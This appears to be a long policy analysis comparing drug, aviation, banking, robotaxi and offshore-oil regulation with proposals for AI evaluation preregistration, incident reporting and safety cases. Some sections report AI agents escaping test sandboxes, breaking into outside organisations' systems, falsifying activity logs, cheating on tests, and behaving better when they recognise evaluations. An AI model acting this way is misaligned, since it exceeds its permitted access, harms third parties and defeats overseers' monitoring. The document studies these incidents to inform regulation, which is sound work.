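Frontier developers have much the same freedom that drug companies had before 2005. They decide which evaluations to run, how much effort to put into them and which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average, even if the developer reports it accurately.

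Tests for dangerous abilities create a further problem, because the developer wants the model to fail them. A drug company has a reason to run a proper trial, since it will probably fail to show that its drug works if it enrols too few patients. A developer has less reason to test thoroughly, because a weak test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts has a 60 percent chance of seeing no successes and could truthfully report that result. With 100 attempts, the chance falls to 0.6 percent.

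California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments, but not to list every test they ran. Suppose a developer runs twelve tests of whether its model helps people make biological weapons, gets alarming results on three, and describes only the other nine. That summary might break the law's ban on misleading statements, but to enforce the ban, the Attorney General would first have to learn about the three tests, which a transparency report wouldn't reveal.

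The EU's Code of Practice requires more. Developers must explain in their reports to the AI Office how they ran and scored their evaluations and how they drew out the model's abilities. They must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples make it harder to show officials only the most reassuring transcripts, but they can't reveal an evaluation that the developer left out. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to register their evaluations before running them.

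### Registering AI evaluations in advance

*Preregistering NLP Research* (Emiel van Miltenburg, Chris van der Lee and Emiel Krahmer, 2021) proposes preregistration for language technology and lists questions for researchers to answer before they begin a study. A version for frontier AI could require a developer to tell the regulator which tests it will run on a new model, what tools the model will get, how many attempts it will make, and what result would stop the release. The developer would then have to report a result for every listed test. Those results should be due at release, because a newer model may have replaced the tested one by the end of the year that drug sponsors are given.

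The FDA asks companies to register the trials they will rely on for approval. An AI regulator could similarly ask developers to register the evaluations they will rely on when deciding whether to release a model. This is more practical than a stricter rule requiring developers to report every run, because they test models automatically throughout training and officials could receive thousands of results with no way of knowing which ones mattered.

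A developer could still try out its tests in private and register only the ones it expects the model to pass. Drug companies can't do this as easily, because a large trial costs millions of dollars and involves hundreds of patients and doctors, any of whom might ask what happened to it. An automated AI test can be cheap and leave no record outside the developer's servers. Registration would therefore work much better if auditors could compare the register with the developer's computing logs.

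To stop developers from training on the tests, the regulator could publish each entry without the questions, which Gray Swan also keeps private. This would not fully solve the problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explored the issue with a simulated market of six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Over 40 simulated months, developers chose what to invest in and customers chose between their models. In some runs, language models made the decisions for the developers, regulator and funders.

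Switching from public to private tests brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on 10 of the 13 tests but moved them further from it on the other three. In one of those three, a test of clinical reasoning, the private version gave less credit for medical knowledge and more for general reasoning, which the developers' models were better at, so scores rose although the models served customers no better. The researchers set these shifts in credit by hand, so the result shows what could happen if a private test measures something slightly different from the public one.

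The simulation did not test mandatory disclosure. Dave and colleagues list SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act as subjects for a later experiment, in which developers might respond to disclosure rules by making their figures look better without changing much else. Their simulated scoreboard publishes only each developer's best score so far, which they describe as a model of how public reporting works. Making it publish every score would be a useful first test of the drug regulators' remedy.

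### Where a model differs from a drug

A drug's chemical formula stays the same once a trial starts, whereas AI developers test a model, find a problem, retrain it and test it again. They should do this, but repeated testing also gives an unsafe model more chances to pass. If a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 20 percent of the time, and the developer tests five slightly different, equally dangerous versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. A register would have to record each version and its results, and the developer should repeat the decisive tests on the version it releases.

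Drug regulators also have outcomes that most doctors accept, such as survival or a standard depression score. Dave and colleagues note that people disagree much more about what an AI evaluation should measure. A developer could register a test in advance and report it in full, even if the test measures little of the real danger. Registration can hold the developer to the test it chose, but someone else has to judge whether that test is a good one.

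The hardest difference to deal with is that a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Models have become much more capable since then.

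Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see it misbehave in 2 percent of runs. The developer could register the test, publish every run and make no false statement. Readers would still underestimate the rate of misbehaviour by a factor of five.

Developers could at least report how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested, and give the rate of misbehaviour separately for those runs. That would miss a model that recognises tests without mentioning them. Records of use after release are a better check, similar to the reports of side effects that drug regulators collect once a drug is on sale, but they arrive only after the model has had a chance to do harm.

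## How incident reporting works in aviation, road vehicles, medicine and cybersecurity

Regulators can learn from failures that occur after a product's release only if somebody reports them. Aviation, medicine and banking have collected such reports for decades and have run into two opposite problems. People may report too little because reporting is a nuisance or gets them into trouble, or so much that officials can't find the cases that matter.

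### Compulsory reports in aviation

After an accident in the United States, the airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal investigator, and send a written report within ten days. An accident is an event in which somebody dies or is badly hurt, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. Airlines must also give immediate notice of certain other events even if nobody was hurt, such as a fire in flight or a flight control failure. The first notice can be short because the NTSB can then examine the wreckage, demand records and question witnesses.

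EU Regulation 376/2014 covers many more events and puts the duty on individuals as well as companies. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and ground staff must report any event on a long official list, which includes near collisions and aircraft that enter a runway without permission. They normally have 72 hours to tell their employer, which has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the employer finds a real safety risk, it must send the authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days and normally a final one within three months. Employers may not punish staff over what they report, except for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

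A mechanic who finds a cracked part reports it if that kind of crack is on the list of reportable defects. Specialists decide later how much the crack matters, so the mechanic doesn't have to work out whether it made a disaster more likely.

### Why American pilots report their mistakes to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

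In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a programme for reporting mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to use it because the FAA could suspend their licences. The agency therefore asked NASA, which had aviation experts and no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

NASA protects pilots by removing names and other identifying details before it shares a report, and the FAA's own rules forbid it from using the reports as evidence against the people who filed them. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as radar, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they can prove they reported it to NASA within ten days. The proof is a stamped slip that NASA cuts from the report form and mails back, keeping no copy.

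This immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, conduct that suggests the pilot is unfit to fly, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and more than two million people have filed since the system began. At least two analysts, typically former pilots or controllers, read each report. Suppose three crews report in the same month that they nearly lined up with the wrong runway at one airport because two sets of lights look alike. An analyst may phone the crews for details before removing their names. NASA then sends an alert to the FAA and the airport, but it can't order the airport to change its lights. NASA also publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter and puts many of the reports in a public database.

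### What the NASA system can take credit for

Flying on US airlines became far safer after 1976, but researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from NASA's incident reporting system, because no comparable group of airlines went without it. Over the same period, airlines installed devices that warn of approaching ground and other aircraft, engines became more reliable, and pilots trained in better simulators. The system can be credited with finding particular hazards that officials didn't know about and reporting them to people who could fix them.

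The reports also can't measure how common a hazard is. If reports of runway mix-ups double in a year, pilots may have made twice as many mistakes, or an article in the newsletter may have prompted more of them to report. NASA warns users that the reports are voluntary and that it hasn't verified them.

Good data on near misses may not lead to any change. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then reviewed records of flights there from October 2021 to December 2024 and counted 15,214 occasions on which a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of them, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA could have done the same count before the collision.

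### Side effects that doctors don't report

Drug regulators depend on reports to find side effects too rare to appear in trials. In the United States, a company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction to its drug must tell the FDA within 15 days. But the company usually learns of these reactions from doctors or patients, who have no duty to report them.

Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of drug side effects reported with the number researchers found by other means. In the median study, 94 percent of side effects went unreported. For serious reactions, the median was 80 percent in general practice and 95 percent in hospitals. A busy doctor may not suspect the drug, may assume the regulator already knows, or may not get around to filling in the form.

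At the median rate, a reaction that harms 1,000 patients produces about 60 reports. That may be enough to alert a regulator to an unusual injury, but report counts are a poor basis for comparing drugs. If a second drug harms 400 patients and doctors report 20 percent of the cases, perhaps because of newspaper coverage, the regulator receives 80 reports and the safer drug looks worse.

### Banks that report too much

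Banks have the opposite problem of reporting too much. American law requires them to report transactions that look like money laundering and punishes them for missing any. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal 2023. In a paper that first appeared in 2007, the economist Előd Takáts explained how heavier fines could lead banks to report so many transactions that investigators end up with less useful information, an effect he called "crying wolf".

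Suppose a bank sees 1,000 transactions that each have a 50 percent chance of being money laundering and another 10,000 with a 2 percent chance. Each report costs $100 to prepare. The bank reports a transaction if

chance of laundering × expected fine > $100

where the expected fine is the fine for a missed case multiplied by the chance that the authorities notice the omission. With an expected fine of $1,000, the bank reports the first group (0.5 × $1,000 = $500) but not the second (0.02 × $1,000 = $20). If the expected fine rises to $10,000, the second group is worth reporting too, because 0.02 × $10,000 = $200.

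Investigators have time for 1,000 cases. The bank has no convincing way to tell them how suspicious it is about each report, so the reports all look alike and the investigators choose at random.

| Expected fine | Reports filed | Laundering cases among them | Cases that investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| $10,000 | 11,000 | 700 | about 64 |

Under the higher fine, banks report 200 more laundering cases, but investigators find 436 fewer. In the extreme case, the bank reports every transaction, and the authorities learn nothing they couldn't learn from its ledger. Takáts found the American record consistent with the model, since as fines rose, banks filed many more reports while prosecutions for money laundering fell. He proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks would think before filing.

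The result depends on investigators being unable to sort the reports themselves, so software that ranked the reports well would remove much of the problem. A regulator overseeing a handful of AI developers is also better placed than one overseeing thousands of banks. But developers run automated tests on their models at a huge scale, so a badly written rule could still produce more reports than the regulator can handle.

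### Robotaxis and the Cruise crash

The closest precedent for AI is a 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. It required more than 100 companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies had one day to report a crash if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a vehicle was towed, or the crash involved a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully automated systems, they also reported less serious crashes monthly. In 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, extending the one-day deadline to five days and exempting some minor crashes.

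These triggers are hard to dispute because a company can see whether an airbag inflated and doesn't have to decide whether its software was at fault. The figures are still a poor basis for ranking companies. The order didn't require companies to report how far their cars had driven, so ten crashes could come from one million miles or ten million. Some manufacturers also receive crash data automatically from the car, while others have to wait for a customer to complain, which makes the better-informed company look more dangerous.

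On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time, but its first reports left out the dragging, although staff had already seen the full video. When staff tried to show the video to officials over a poor internet connection, they didn't mention the dragging.

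California's motor vehicle department learned about the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's later fines totaled about $2.1 million: $112,500 from California's utilities commission, $1.5 million from NHTSA, and $500,000 in a criminal case in which Cruise admitted to filing a false report. Losing the permits cost the company far more. General Motors, which had spent around $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

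The omission came to light because the crash happened on a public street, with an injured woman, emergency crews and a video that officials could demand. When an AI model misbehaves inside a developer's network, the only record is often a log the developer keeps.

### Four years of defining a cyber incident

In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It will require companies in sectors such as energy, health care and finance to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Congress left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which companies and incidents to cover, and the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

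CISA's draft rule, published in April 2024, would have covered any "substantial loss" of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems, serious effects on the safety of its operations, disruption of its business, and break-ins through a supplier. The agency estimated that about 316,000 organisations would have had to comply. Companies objected that the draft covered too many firms and too many minor events, and that it duplicated existing requirements. A 2023 government review had already counted 45 federal duties to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies.

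CISA postponed the final rule, which was due in October 2025. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there was still no settled definition in June 2026. Khan was commenting on OpenAI's plan for a federal AI law, which relies on the phrase "critical safety incident", and expected that phrase to present the same difficulty.

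The definition took so long because it determines most of the cost. Almost every large company faces break-in attempts daily, so a small change in wording can add or remove thousands of reports. California avoided the delay by writing its definition into SB 53 itself. The law took effect within months, but the state's Office of Emergency Services can't widen the definition when a new kind of incident appears.

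### What AI developers must report

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It has four categories:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
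- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The last category needs no victim, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

California's statute, which CounselStack reproduces, requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public, including victims, can also report directly to the state, but the office that receives these reports doesn't have to review them. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to.

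The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Updates are due every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, and filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

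California normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, whereas New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. A short deadline gives officials a chance to warn other possible victims, but the first report will contain less information.

### The incidents of July 2026

That July, two developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with their usual safeguards off, in an environment that should have had no internet access. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and that 700 joined the attack.

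Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. OpenAI says its own security team had noticed the activity, but California alleges in its lawsuit that the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models gained access to real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left the connection open. In one case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software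 package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. In the third, the model stopped after identifying its target as real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. A duty to report incidents within a few days of discovery would have made no difference for three months, because nobody had checked the test logs. A law would close that gap only if it made developers review those logs regularly.

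OpenAI's case raises a different question about when discovery happens. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June to agents using the message board to move through its network, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. The table applies each deadline as if all the laws had been in force and covered both companies' incidents.

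| | OpenAI, counting from the 27 June alert | Anthropic, counting from its discovery on 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois (72 hours) | 30 June | 27 July |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach (5 days) | 2 July | 29 July |
| California (15 days) | 12 July | 8 August |
| Actual public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July |

If the reporting period had begun with the alert, even California's deadline would have passed four days before Hugging Face went public. OpenAI would easily have met that deadline if the period had begun only when it connected the attack to its own tests. Starting the period at that later point gives a company that misjudges an alarm more time to report than one that takes it seriously. CIRCIA's standard of reasonable belief would reduce this problem somewhat, and a rule that named the triggering event, such as agents leaving their test environment, would reduce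 it more.

### Whether any law required a report

Under SB 53, three of the four categories clearly didn't apply, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. Commentators disagreed about the fourth. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, arguing that the test was designed to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading seems to fit the law's wording better.

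Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Mission Local reports that a later investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. This considerably strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive. But state officials had already said that the attack fell below the threshold, and a company could still argue that a break-in with limited damage didn't demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's incidents were further from qualifying, because its models mostly believed they were in a simulation and there is no sign that they deceived the company.

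The European rule is broader. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents might not be. The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed harm, as quoted in the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft guide for a different group of AI companies. OpenAI might therefore have had nothing to report if it had stopped its agents before they left its own network.

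OpenAI's record in Brussels shows how unclear the threshold for reporting is. It filed a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over that spring and used to pass messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report. OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, when Euractiv asked the Commission about it (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). Euractiv noted that the law doesn't say clearly how severe an incident must be to require a report. By October the EU's AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews called the first test of enforcement in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents,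 according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

The public first learned of the July incidents from a victim's announcement and two companies' voluntary statements. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed another incident, in which an Anthropic model with permitted internet access took unauthorised actions during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges this incident. The companies' voluntary statements contained far more detail than California's form requires. But OpenAI published its statement after Hugging Face had gone public, and that statement prompted Anthropic to begin its search, so much of this disclosure depended on one victim noticing and announcing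 the attack.

### Near misses

Aviation regulators study near misses because accidents are too rare to learn enough from. If an industry has 300 close calls for every disaster, a decade with two disasters also has about 600 close calls in which regulators could have spotted the cause earlier. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that AI developers report harms "that did not materialize" as well as those that did. They pointed out that the main public database of AI incidents, with more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harm from systems already in use.

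The state laws have nearly the same gap. An aviation rule with California's first three categories would require a report when a plane crashed and hurt someone but not when two planes missed each other by 100 feet. Arnold and Llerena argue that loss of control and theft of a model should be reportable even if they cause no harm. More generally, they would decide what is reportable by whether an event is likely to change what officials believe about the risks. They also object that SB 53 makes a company judge whether an incident demonstrates greater catastrophic risk before reporting it, although the purpose of reporting is to answer that question.

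A standard of "likely to change what officials believe" would be hard to enforce, and the experience of the banks suggests that companies facing large fines would report everything. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found only six in which a model broke into outside systems. If models had tried to cheat in 14 percent of those runs, the rate that British testers measured for GPT-5.4, a rule covering every attempt would have produced nearly 20,000 reports.

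NHTSA's division between prompt and monthly reports would suit AI better. Developers could report promptly whenever a model reached the internet without permission, entered an outside system, or disabled or falsified monitoring, whether or not it did any damage. They could report lesser misbehaviour as a monthly count, along with the number of runs, the equivalent of the missing mileage figure. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest a simple first notice for urgent cases and a fuller report after the company has dealt with the problem. California could make such changes by amending SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it that August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

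Someone also has to investigate the reports. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine its agents' behaviour over an 18-day period, but Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. The NTSB would not accept such terms from an airline. California's emergency services office can't demand logs, so it would have to rely on the Attorney General to learn what a developer had left out of a report.

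A confidential channel like NASA's would be harder to copy. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears the FAA, which can promise not to punish the pilot. An engineer at an AI company is more likely to fear the employer, and no regulator can grant immunity from an employer's punishment. NASA can also hide a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others, whereas only a few companies train frontier models. If a report described agents escaping through a particular piece of software, people in the industry could probably guess the company, and colleagues might guess who wrote it.

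## Safety cases and the duty to argue that a system is safe enough

In a few hazardous industries, operators must explain in advance why they believe a serious accident is unlikely enough, in addition to reporting incidents afterward. This explanation is called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain began to require safety cases for oil and gas platforms after the deadliest offshore accident in history, and some AI developers have recently started to write similar documents.

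### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil platform in the British North Sea, operated by the American company Occidental. On the evening of 6 July 1988 one of its pumps stopped, and the night staff tried to start another without knowing that someone had removed its safety valve, according to the official inquiry, as reported in the record of parliamentary debates (Hansard 1990). Gas leaked and exploded. The walls between sections of the platform could hold back a fire but not a blast, and neighbouring platforms kept pumping into the pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha. The disaster killed 167 people, many of them from smoke in the accommodation block while they waited for helicopters that could not land.

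Government inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the fire. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found their conclusions in "striking contrast" to what witnesses later described. Cullen also blamed the platform's managers. They had received reports that a large fire would be almost impossible to fight, but had rejected extra shut-off valves and fireproofing as impractical. Decades later, Cullen told a conference that the managers had shown a "dangerously superficial approach" to safety, according to The Press and Journal, a Scottish newspaper.

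Until then, regulators had applied one set of rigid rules to every platform and sent inspectors to check compliance. Oil & Gas Journal's *SAFETY MANAGEMENT CHANGING IN U.K. NORTH SEA* (1991) describes a new approach that required each operator to identify the hazards on its own platform and show how it would control them. While a prescriptive rule might specify the thickness of a fire wall, a goal-setting rule requires the operator to protect workers from fire and explain why its chosen method will work, even if the platform has a layout that no rule-writer thought of.

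The new regulations came into force in 1993. After a transitional period ending on 30 November 1995, nobody could legally operate an offshore installation in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, had accepted its safety case. This moved the burden of proof to operators, who had to persuade the HSE that a platform was safe enough before they could run it. Inspectors no longer had to find a broken rule to stop a dangerous platform.

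### The parts of a safety case

In a safety case, the operator makes a claim about safety, gives an argument for it, supplies evidence for each step of the argument, and states the context in which it holds. One requirement that followed the Cullen report was a temporary refuge, where workers could shelter from a fire. A simplified argument for a refuge might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
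| Claim | Everyone on board can survive a major gas fire until they leave the platform |
| Argument | Everyone can reach the refuge in 10 minutes; its walls resist the fire for two hours; smoke can't get in; rescuers can remove everyone within 90 minutes |
| Evidence | Timed drills, furnace tests of the walls, leak tests of doors and vents, evacuation exercises |
| Context | At most 150 people on board; valves cut off gas from connected platforms within one minute |

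An inspector with a checklist could pass the drills, walls, doors and evacuation plan, but an operator writing a safety case also has to explain why those four results mean that people will survive. A careful reader of that explanation would notice that the two-hour figure depends on the valves. In this example, nobody tested for a stuck valve. If one stuck, gas would keep feeding the fire and the walls might fail early. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt an argument, such as this one, a "defeater".

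Every additional step also adds some doubt. If the conclusion depends on four independent claims and the operator is 95 percent sure of each, it can be only about 81 percent sure (0.95^4) that all four are true. A long document of reasonable claims can therefore provide rather weak support for its conclusion.

### How safe is safe enough

British law requires operators to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, a standard engineers call ALARP, rather than remove it entirely. In 1949 the Court of Appeal, ruling on the death of a coal miner, explained that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test favours safety more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which rejects a precaution as soon as its cost exceeds its benefit.

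Suppose a new fire wall would cut the chance of a fire that kills 50 people from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 5,000, and the platform will run for another 20 years. The expected number of lives saved is

(0.001 − 0.0002) × 50 × 20 = 0.8

British officials value preventing one death at roughly £2 million, so the wall's benefit is about £1.6 million. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the operator must build the wall unless it costs more than £4.8 million.

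| Cost of the wall | Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | Gross disproportion, with a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| £1m | Build it | Build it |
| £3m | Don't build it | Build it |
| £30m | Don't build it | The operator may refuse |

The law doesn't fix the factor. HSE guidance has cited values from about 2 to 10, with higher ones for greater risks. Inspectors expect a company to follow established good practice first, and then to use calculations like this one for the choices that remain. HSE also normally treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker as intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce.

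### What it takes to get a case accepted

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes how the regulator handled its first safety cases. Operators of all 216 existing installations submitted theirs by the deadline. HSE's specialists then sent written notes about problems, and the operator had to resolve the most serious ones before HSE would accept the safety case. By March 1995 the specialists had sent 588 notes about matters that would or might prevent acceptance, and had settled 545 of them.

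About 10 percent of the notes in HSE's sample led to improvements in equipment or management, and the rest produced clearer explanations or more information. Individual improvements cost between about £10,000 and £8 million. One operator strengthened the fire protection on the route to its lifeboats. Another could not show that the risks on its drilling rig were tolerable, so it withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. HSE argued that the benefit was greater than its notes showed, because operators who expected close questioning had fixed problems before submitting their cases.

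Acceptance means the regulator finds the operator's demonstration adequate. The operator remains responsible for the platform, and inspectors later check whether the operator does what it promised. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), HSE and the Secretary of State decide jointly whether to accept a case. Operators must review their cases at least every five years, and may need new acceptance for a major change.

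The public rarely sees an offshore safety case. HSE tells the operator and workers' representatives its decision, and the representatives also receive a summary of the case. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers in the regime's early years, more than one in five wrongly thought HSE was responsible for writing the safety cases. But 72 percent said that requiring an accepted case made them more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks.

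Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. An operator needs a site licence, must keep its safety case up to date, and needs the regulator's permission to pass important stages, such as starting up a reactor. Inspectors also use numerical targets. For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, they look for a total frequency below 1 in 100,000 a year and ideally below 1 in 10 million. Companies seeking approval of a new reactor design have published large parts of their safety reports and invited comments, leaving out security details and trade secrets.

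### Did the offshore rules make platforms safer?

HSE compared the operators' own estimates of risk before and after planned improvements at 13 installations. The expected number of deaths fell by about 70 percent, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for most of the reduction. On one of them, a worker's estimated annual risk of death was 3.9 in 1,000, nearly four times HSE's usual limit, and the planned work would reduce it to 0.83 in 1,000.

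These figures are predictions supplied by the companies that wanted HSE's acceptance, and many of the improvements were still unfinished. HSE acknowledged that the safety case was not the only reason for the improvements. Companies had already begun to improve their platforms after Piper Alpha, other regulations had changed, and some owners were rebuilding old platforms for commercial reasons. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said the safety-case rules had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to the Cullen report.

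By the end of 1995, the industry had spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion complying with the rules. Managers mostly supported the system, though many complained about paperwork and some doubted the calculated risk figures. HSE called its evaluation interim, but hardly any stronger evidence followed. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners believe they do. Disasters are too rare for a simple before-and-after count to show whether safety cases work, and no country has randomly required them on some platforms and not others.

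### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe in a compartment where the crew had no way to put out a fire.

The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to document its safety rather than as an investigation. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards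 open and another 30 percent unclassified, but had given its customer the impression that the work was complete.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that this kind of failure is inherent in the method. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson recommended that engineers instead assume the system is unsafe and look for ways it could cause an accident.

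Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one already includes this search. Its writers should list every defeater they can think of, and either answer each one or state openly that they can't. Someone with no stake in the result should then look for more. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but to rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter and understandable to the people who operate the system.

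These replies have limits, as the Nimrod case shows, because an independent adviser was involved from early on and did not stop the process. An outside reviewer probably needs both the power and the willingness to block the decision. HSE could keep a platform shut, which gave operators a commercial reason to answer its 588 notes.

### Early proposals for AI

In March 2024, Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen set out four kinds of argument that a developer could make for the safety of an advanced AI system:

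- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause one but would not, because it behaves as its developer intends.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that people have good reason to trust have judged it safe.

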